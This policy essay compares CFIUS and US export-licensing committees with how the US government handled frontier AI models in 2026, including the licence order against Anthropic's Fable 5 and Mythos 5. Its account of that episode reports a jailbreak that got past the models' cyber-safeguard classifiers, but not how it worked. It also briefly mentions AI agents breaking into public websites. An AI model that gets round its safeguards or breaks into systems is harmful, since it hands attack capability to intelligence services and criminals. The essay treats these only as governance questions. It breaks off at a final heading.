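# Designing interagency bodies for AI risk decisions: lessons from CFIUS and export licensing

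## What an interagency decision body is and why its members disagree

An interagency body is a standing group of government departments that must reach one decision together. Governments create such bodies for questions that fall within several departments' duties. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. A hierarchy of committees under the Commerce Department settles disputes over licences to export goods that have both civilian and military uses. In 2026, largely the same departments took up the terms on which developers release their most capable artificial intelligence models, and who may obtain the computing power to train and run them. A government that wants a standing body for these questions has to decide who sits on it, how it reaches decisions, where a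 losing member can appeal, what evidence members see, and how to prevent any one interest from controlling it. CFIUS and the export licensing committees have decades of experience with each of these choices.

### One licence, four departments

The licence applications for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, show why the departments disagree. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export licensing, normally decides such cases with other departments. Commerce sent the applications to the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, which had 30 days to respond, according to The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*.

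Each department judges an export licence application by different concerns. Mi-Yong Kim, who from 2015 to 2021 chaired the Operating Committee, the first committee to hear disputes among agencies over a licence, described these concerns in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Commerce runs the licensing system and knows the market, so it considers how a refusal would affect American industry. If the buyer can easily get a substitute elsewhere, a refusal hurts the American exporter and helps a foreign competitor without reducing the buyer's supply. Defense asks whether and how the export could strengthen the recipient country's military. Energy, which has the government's nuclear expertise, asks whether the item could be used in nuclear weapons work. State asks how the sale would affect relations with the recipient country and American aims there. The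 licensing regulations, BIS's *Part 750*, divide the concerns in a similar way. They list nuclear nonproliferation as Energy's primary concern and a much wider range for State, from missile technology to crime control and sanctions.

Each agency might answer those questions differently for the H200. Commerce might find that a Chinese firm refused the chip will buy a Chinese one instead, and that the purchase will help its maker develop a better one. Defense might find that the H200 would speed up work for the Chinese military. Energy might find that the buyer's data centre could run weapons calculations, and State that allies who have restricted their own exports at Washington's request would resent the sale. All four findings can be true, so more study of the chip would not resolve the conflict. The agencies would still have to decide how much military risk is worth accepting to keep a given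 share of the market. An official can know one side of that trade-off very well without knowing how to weigh it against the other. In early 2026, Digital Watch's *US security process delays Nvidia chip sales* described this sort of impasse over the H200, with Commerce's analysis finished and State still seeking additional safeguards.

Many disputes have more ordinary causes. According to Kim, those that usually reached the Operating Committee included disputes over new information about a buyer, different readings of a regulation, and conflicting decisions in similar earlier cases. Better facts or a clearer rule can settle these. Most applications cause no dispute, and traditionally only about 1% went to the committee. Kim also wrote that Commerce does not simply speak for exporters, and that it votes to deny any sale that would clearly harm American soldiers or help spread weapons of mass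 destruction, whatever the economic cost. Kim's account is not neutral, because Kim had helped run the process and was defending it against an amendment in Congress that would have let one agency's view dominate. However, the small share of disputed cases is consistent with the account.

An instruction to put national security first does not resolve the harder cases, because the departments disagree about what national security requires. Kim conceded that outside obvious military or proliferation cases, agencies define the term according to their missions, the facts and, to an extent, the political climate. The dispute over selling H200 chips to China is an example. When Commerce eased the licensing policy, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gave the purpose of the sales as "to strengthen national security". The reasoning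 was that American chips would cut demand for Chinese ones and keep American firms ahead. Opponents also cited national security, arguing that the chips would strengthen China's military and shrink the American lead in AI.

Legislation has not removed the ambiguity. The CFIUS statute provides that national security includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, then lists ten factors to consider, among them domestic production for defence, American technological leadership and the effect of a deal on military sales to hostile countries. An eleventh entry allows the President or the committee to consider any other factor they think appropriate. Because the statute does not rank these factors, two members can apply them conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions.

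Departments also sometimes take positions that their missions would not suggest. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), citing six unnamed sources, describes a November 2026 dispute over companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It reports that Treasury and the US Trade Representative, both economic offices, sided with Defense and State in favour of restrictions, while Commerce alone held out and warned of a trade war. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted the Commerce Secretary and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. If the account is broadly right, a charter's author cannot predict votes from the list of member departments alone, because the views of each department's head also matter.

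### The two AI decisions

The first decision concerns the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), created the category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. Under the order, developers can choose whether to give the government access to these models before release, and the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

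The second decision concerns compute access, the ability to buy advanced AI chips or rent their use through a cloud service. Renting matters because a company in China can use chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to close that route, and it took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also extended licensing to chip sales in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to Johnson's *Commerce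 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Both decisions are harder than a typical export licence, and evidence is one reason. An official can look up a machine tool's specifications, but a new model's abilities become clear only through testing, and its developer tests it first. Under the 2026 order, the government gets access to a covered model only if the developer agrees, and for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. With rented computing, the data-centre operator knows the customer best, which is why the November rule makes data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters responsible for investigating customers' ownership. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Agencies must "develop and maintain" their cyber tests under the order, which implies that a fixed test was expected to go stale. Commerce also changed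 chip policy in both directions within a year, loosening the rules for H200-class chips in January 2026 and tightening the rules on remote access in November.

Releasing a powerful AI model can cause serious harm, and so can holding it back, though the victims of holding it back are harder to identify. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, but it can also help the hospital find the flaws first. The June order made strong cyber capability the trigger for government scrutiny. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

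Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. The President can order a foreign buyer to sell an American company years after the purchase if the parties never notified CFIUS of the deal. BIS can revoke an export licence without notice, but that does not bring back chips already delivered. A cloud provider can cut off a renter, but the renter keeps any model already trained on the rented chips. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, have been published. A refusal is formally easier to reverse, but the months of delay may have lost a company a sale or left a network unpatched.

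### CFIUS and the export-licensing committees

CFIUS judges whether a foreign investment threatens national security. It grew out of executive orders, the first issued in 1975. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, amid concern over Japanese purchases of defence-related firms, gave the committee itself a statutory basis in 2007 and widened its reach in 2018. The governing provision is section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The nine voting members are the Secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The statute lists the first seven, and President George W. Bush added the other two through *Executive Order 13456*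 (American Presidency Project, 2008). The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence sit without a vote, and five White House offices may observe or take part. The committee reviews takeovers that could give a foreigner control of an American business, smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of land near military sites or at ports. It can suspend a deal during its review and attach conditions to an approval to reduce the risk, which is called mitigation. Only the President can prohibit a deal.

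The export-licensing committees resolve disputes over individual licences. President Clinton gave them their present form in Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), which rested on emergency economic powers. Since 2018 they have operated alongside a permanent export-control statute. The U.S. Code provides that the President must rely on Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence under that statute. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote at every level. The 1995 order named a fifth member, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which State absorbed in 1999. Military and intelligence representatives attend without a vote. A Commerce civil servant chairs the Operating Committee, which takes only applications on which the reviewing agencies disagree. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP),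 made up of assistant secretaries, is the next level up. The cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board (EARB) is above ACEP and is the last step before the President. Commerce also chairs a separate End-User Review Committee, which decides which foreign parties go on the Entity List, the US list of parties to whom exports need a special licence.

Outsiders can do little to scrutinize or challenge decisions in either system, so the bodies' internal rules matter a great deal. Courts cannot review the President's decision to block a foreign purchase, and the 1995 order expressly gave companies no right to challenge its procedures in court. Exporters learn the result of a disputed application but, Kim wrote, not the details of what the agencies told one another.

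### The vocabulary of joint decisions

The most basic of those rules sets how the members' recommendations become one decision. Under a consensus rule, the body acts only if no member objects. If eight CFIUS members are ready to clear a purchase after the first review but the ninth tells the chair that it carries an unmitigated threat, the committee must open a full investigation. Under majority vote, three departments on the ACEP can refuse a licence that the fourth wants to grant. If they split two against two, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands. A body can also let its chair decide alone after hearing the members' recommendations, subject to appeal. The chair of the Operating Committee usually has that power and can approve a sale that Defense opposed.

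Escalation means moving a disputed case to more senior officials. If Defense loses before the Operating Committee chair, for example, it has five days to appeal to the ACEP, and a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post must sign the request. A default is the outcome of a case if the body reaches no decision in time. Defaults can also apply to a single member, so a department that sends BIS no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection.

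Information asymmetry exists when one participant in a decision knows relevant things that the others do not. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says* describes an example from export licensing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's data systems did not give the other reviewing departments easy access to all relevant information about the parties to a sale.

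Capture occurs when a body's decisions gradually shift towards the interests of a firm, an industry, one member agency or a political patron. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. For example, a licensing office that gets all its market data from exporters may, after some years, stop checking their claims that buyers could get the same product elsewhere.

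## How the US government ruled on frontier models in 2026

The US government ruled on individual frontier models several times in 2026, but no standing body like CFIUS or the ACEP made the decisions. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, divided a voluntary review among several agencies. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary restricted two models under a separate export-control power. By July, White House officials were reportedly choosing which companies could use new models first.

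### The division of work under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order directs the Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security to design the review. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. The three secretaries must consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's assistant for science and technology; and the Commerce Secretary, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Other agencies take part only "as appropriate", according to the text in the Federal Register. The Departments of State and Energy, which vote on disputed export licences, have no guaranteed role in designing the review.

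Commerce's place on the consultation list was a late change. Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) noted two main differences between that draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the time the government can have a model before other partners receive it from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also routes the consultation through the Commerce Secretary, whereas the draft sent it straight to the director of the standards institute.

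The designers had until 1 August to produce a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA director determines the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense officials. The director does not have to consult Treasury or Commerce, although Treasury helps to design the process. This arrangement is close to the one in export licensing, where the chair decides, except that it provides no appeal.

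A developer can ask whether the framework covers a model still in development. The developer also works with the government to select the "trusted partners" that receive the model early. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

An article on the order in Just Security argued that the administration had little choice but to rule out a mandatory licence, because it could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Handing over a model is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

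The order contains no rule for resolving disagreements among the agencies. If the NSA wanted to study a model for the full 30 days, while CISA wanted hospitals to have it at once to find flaws in their own systems, neither agency would have a veto or a right of appeal, and no chair could settle the matter. The order also does not specify what happens if the 30 days end without agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and left unclear which organisations would do the technical work and with what resources.

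In June, a general provision in Section 5 of the order mattered more than these gaps because it leaves intact any authority that a department already holds by law. Commerce had only a consulting role in the voluntary review, but it could therefore still use its export-control powers against a particular model.

### The licence order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

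Within three days, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that about 24 hours of hurried discussion followed, and that it remained unclear whether any third party had checked the findings.

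Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice" and covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

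Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. Three days later the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export powers, with implications for the wider AI industry. Commerce partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

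Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

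Legion LegalTech, a start-up that uses Anthropic's models in litigation software, had meanwhile sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never ruled on whether Commerce had the power it used.

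### The government's case and the company's

Lutnick's stated concern was espionage. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). The letter did not connect this fear to the jailbreak, but the two are plausibly linked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected defenders. A broad jailbreak would have given those abilities to any user, including a foreign intelligence service. Fable 5 was already in public use, so taking time to check the jailbreak report would have left the suspected weakness open.

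Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

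Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities in the Amazon tests and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed for the exploit reproduced the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If those results are right, blocking Fable 5 kept little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

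Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement would be stronger evidence if it had published its own findings. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations soon after the June order.

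The government can point to one concrete result, a new classifier that Anthropic trained during the shutdown and that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic could perhaps have made the same change while Fable 5 stayed available, but the government's evidence that a full suspension was urgent has never become public.

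The secrecy also encouraged suspicion about motives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that a federal judge found in August that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. That ruling concerned a different department and measure, so it does not establish why Lutnick acted. Rasser made the more useful point that even a sound technical case needed a trusted process to evaluate it and a choice of proportionate remedies.

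### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. Requiring a licence for every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also found no precedent for controlling access to a model rather than its transfer.

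The distinction matters because someone who uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines, never receives a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined whether such use counts as an export under BIS's regulations. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is also an export, which the regulations call a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An Anthropic employee who works directly with the model's weights probably does receive the technology, but an ordinary customer sees neither the weights nor the source code.

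Earlier BIS rules favour the company's side. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed. BIS also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. It excludes object code even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with great effort.

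Commerce would probably answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that if enough use can transfer a model's abilities, access to the model amounts to release. The Harvard essay found this hard to reconcile with the treatment of object code. It also discussed law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and identified no such answers.

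The provisions Lutnick cited also did not clearly fit the licence requirement. One regulation concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the requirement covered foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section gives Commerce a better argument for controlling the models, but it does not settle whether answering a prompt exports them. The essay called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion's suit is no longer pending, so a charter that relied on the same power would face the same uncertainty.

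The choice of legal power also determined who took part. A letter that creates a new licence requirement comes before any application, so the Operating Committee had no dispute to hear. Defense, State and Energy would have had a formal vote only if Anthropic had applied for a licence and the reviewing agencies had disagreed.

### Who got early access

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next case, and this time the government issued no public order. OpenAI had planned to launch the model publicly, but on 26 June it released it only to a small group of partners. The company attributed the change to a government request and said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Chief executive Sam Altman called the delay "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing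 System* (2026), which set out this sequence, argued that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank persistently criticises the administration, but it accepted that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled the list of partners. In its statement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the government. Gao (2026) wrote in a Chinese news report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, that officials had to approve access one user at a time.

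In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies and other entities could use the latest AI models, according to a copy of the report in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users, but one source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. A source also said that Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of approving access.

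A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, saying that all testing and meetings were voluntary and that companies alone decided the timing and scope of their launches. OpenAI's public statement shows that a government request changed the launch of GPT-5.6, even if complying was voluntary. The evidence for a general approval rule is weaker because it comes from CNBC's unnamed sources.

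Such a rule would also go beyond the June order. The order created the clearinghouse, led by Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and gave it no role in choosing who receives a model. Under a separate provision, developers select trusted partners in collaboration with the government. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published in August, De Mooy (2026) wrote that roughly 100 organisations had access and that no eligibility criteria were public. A hospital or small security firm left off the list could not tell whether it had failed to meet some criterion or had never been considered.

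### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff then reviewed the finished text with a larger group of companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. The order classified the tests and threshold but not the framework itself. The official explained that unclassified material was not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone.

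Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the government's 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they meant to release, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

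The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Developers cannot recall these models once they are released. One argument for the exemption is competition with China. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. American rules could not have stopped that release, and burdens on American open models might have helped their Chinese rivals. But government review of closed models gives limited protection if open ones reach similar cyber capabilities.

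Axios reported that various officials would take part in each review under the August framework, which did not put one office in charge. Gao named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick as joint leaders of the work. Two of the three come from departments that the NSA director is not required to consult on the threshold. None of these accounts describes how the three would settle a disagreement.

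Pressure to publish the framework continued into the autumn. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right called for its release in September and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. At the end of that month, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties about which models it covered and who could read it. No report of its publication had appeared by early December.

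### Which steps of an orderly decision were present

The table compares the June licence order with the voluntary review, using the executive order's text and press accounts of the framework.

| Step | Licence order of 12 June | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Partly present: Lutnick cited export-control law, but its reach is disputed | Present for voluntary cooperation; absent for compulsory approval |
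| Known test for coverage | Missing: the letter named two models and gave no general test | Missing for the public: the threshold is classified |
| Identified decision-maker | Present: the Commerce Secretary | Partly present: the NSA director sets the threshold, but no one clearly decides on partners or release |
| Rule for agency disagreements | Missing at the stage when Commerce imposed the licence | Missing from the executive order |
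| Evidence shared with the developer | Partly present: verbal at first, with a joint review later | Partly present: agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Time limit | Missing: "until further notice" | Partly present: up to 30 days' access, with no stated default |
| Measures short of a shutdown | Late: partial approval came after two weeks | Present: early access for selected partners |
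| Independent appeal | Partly present: a customer sued, but the case ended without a ruling | Missing from the executive order |
| Published reasons | Missing, apart from brief statements | Missing: the framework is unpublished |

An emergency could explain why Commerce acted within a day of the warning, but it explains less well why the letter had no expiry date or why no written account of the evidence followed once the models were offline. A temporary order could have taken effect just as quickly, then lapsed unless the agencies confirmed it and gave their reasons.

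The government can publish some of its rules while keeping its test methods secret. De Mooy pointed out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. With a similar screen for AI, developers would know in advance whether to expect a review. This screen would be harder to design because the computing power used in training is the easiest quantity to publish but a poor measure of danger. Developers can stay just below a limit, or improve a model after training with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore proposed pairing a public screen with classified capability tests and giving officials authority to update the criteria as the technology changes.

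## Choosing between a committee, a lead agency and a new regulator

A charter must first name who has the legal power to decide, as distinct from who takes part. At least six offices had a role in the voluntary review of June 2026, but only the NSA director could declare a model covered. The Commerce Secretary used a different power to restrict two models.

Governments usually assign this kind of power in one of four ways. They can give it to a committee of equals, in which each member has a vote or a veto. CFIUS comes closest to this form. They can have a lead agency decide after consulting others, as Commerce does with most export licences. They can also create a new agency, as Congress did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or give the decision to a single minister, as Britain does for foreign investment.

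| Form | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of equals | Slow when members disagree | Broad, since each department brings its own staff | Weak: no one member owns the result | A firm must persuade several departments, but one holdout may be enough to stall a case |
| Lead agency that consults | Fairly fast | Deep in the lead agency's own field | Clear: one agency signs | The lead agency's mission and usual clients colour its decisions |
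| New statutory agency | Slow to set up, faster afterwards | Congress can design it for the task, but specialists are scarce | Clear, with its own budget and hearings | Depends on who appoints its head and who supplies its staff |
| Single minister | Fastest | Depends on advisers | Clearest on who decided, often weak on why | Lobbyists and party leaders need to move only one person |

### A single minister: Britain's investment law

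The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets one British cabinet minister examine, restrict or undo acquisitions on national security grounds. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain work in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Such a deal is void if completed without approval. The minister has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a full assessment. That assessment can take another 30 working days, and the minister can add 45 more. To make a final order, the minister must reasonably believe that the deal creates a national security risk, and the order must be necessary and proportionate.

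A unit of civil servants prepares each case with advice from other departments and the intelligence agencies. These advisers have no vote, so they cannot deadlock. The system handles a large caseload. In the year to March 2024, the unit received 906 notifications, and ministers called in 41 deals and made five final orders, according to the government's annual report.

Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, illustrates how much the model relies on that unit. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, took full control of the factory in July 2021. The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, called in the deal for review in May 2022. Jacob Rees-Mogg succeeded him but soon left, and Grant Shapps had been in the post for three weeks when he ordered Nexperia to sell 86% of the factory that November. Shapps had little time to learn the case, although he had the full legal power to decide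 it.

The business department also had a conflict of interest, because it courted foreign investors while screening them. In 2023 the government moved the unit to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments and has no industry to promote. The move left the minister's powers under the Act unchanged but altered which colleagues and priorities could influence the decision.

A company can challenge an order in court, but British judges give ministers wide latitude on national security. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by the investment firm LetterOne, which a minister had ordered to sell a broadband company. Accountability therefore comes mostly from Parliament and from the duty to publish a notice of each final order. Lutnick's licence order of 12 June was also in practice one minister's decision, but without the British timetable, published notice or proportionality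 test.

### When shared authority helps and when it blurs responsibility

American law more often spreads power over a problem among several agencies than gives it to one. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that this brings in different expertise, lets agencies check one another, and means that an industry that has won over one agency still has to deal with the rest. The drawbacks are duplicated work, contradictory decisions and gaps that each agency expects another to fill. They generally preferred better coordination to merging the agencies.

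They also showed that a duty to consult can vary in strength. A statute may leave consultation to the lead agency's discretion or require it. It may go further and require the lead agency to respond publicly to the advice, or to follow it unless the agency gives reasons for not doing so. The strongest duty requires the other agency's consent, which amounts to a veto. The June 2026 order requires the NSA director to consult CISA about which models are covered, but not to answer CISA's objections. Requiring written answers would give CISA more influence without letting it block a decision.

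Bijal Shah's *Uncovering Coordinated Interagency Adjudication* (2015) examines agencies that jointly decide cases affecting a particular person or company. A ruling on one developer's model is such a case. The affected party needs to know which agency made each finding to contest the right one.

Dividing the work among agencies helps most when parts of the question can be answered separately. NSA analysts can test whether a model finds and exploits software flaws while Energy's laboratories independently test whether it helps with nuclear weapons design. The final judgement about whether the combined risk is acceptable can't be split up this way. If several officials share it informally, each can say the others were responsible. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had serious faults, but because he signed it, members of Congress and customers knew whom to question or sue. By contrast, OpenAI held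 back GPT-5.6 after a government request that no official publicly signed.

### Who would decide under the American proposals

Congress has considered most of these forms. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks in which they considered four options for overseeing frontier models: an interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. Commerce had its standards institute and export-control staff, while Energy had the national laboratories and long experience with powerful computers. That December the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in Commerce. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

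Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme run by the department before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still pressing for a vote a year later. They wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," and by then could cite incidents in which AI agents had broken into public websites.

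In the July 2026 article on the Anthropic shutdown, Martijn Rasser called for a separate AI security review agency, created by statute, with dedicated emergency powers, adequate funding and protection against capture. Under the proposal, allied governments would in time recognise one another's reviews. Rasser anticipated the objection that industry or the President would come to control the agency, and replied that one company's unverified claims had already driven a government decision in June. That is a fair criticism of the existing arrangement, but it does not show that a new agency would resist pressure better. The Supreme Court made independence harder in 2020, when it ruled in *Seila Law* that Congress could not shield the single head of the consumer finance agency from dismissal by the President, and an AI agency with one director would face the same problem.

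Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several of these bodies would compete, because Ball thinks that nobody yet knows the best method and that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. They would oversee whole companies rather than individual models, which developers update almost weekly.

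The government would still need someone to authorise the private bodies and withdraw authorisation from lax ones. A multi-member commission could suit that role. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members on staggered terms, with no more than three from one party, so a change of administration does not immediately replace them all. A commission would be less suited to stopping a dangerous model overnight. An opt-in scheme also could not reach a developer that stayed out. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups rejected reliance on industry rules and asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards.

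#### Anthropic's court test

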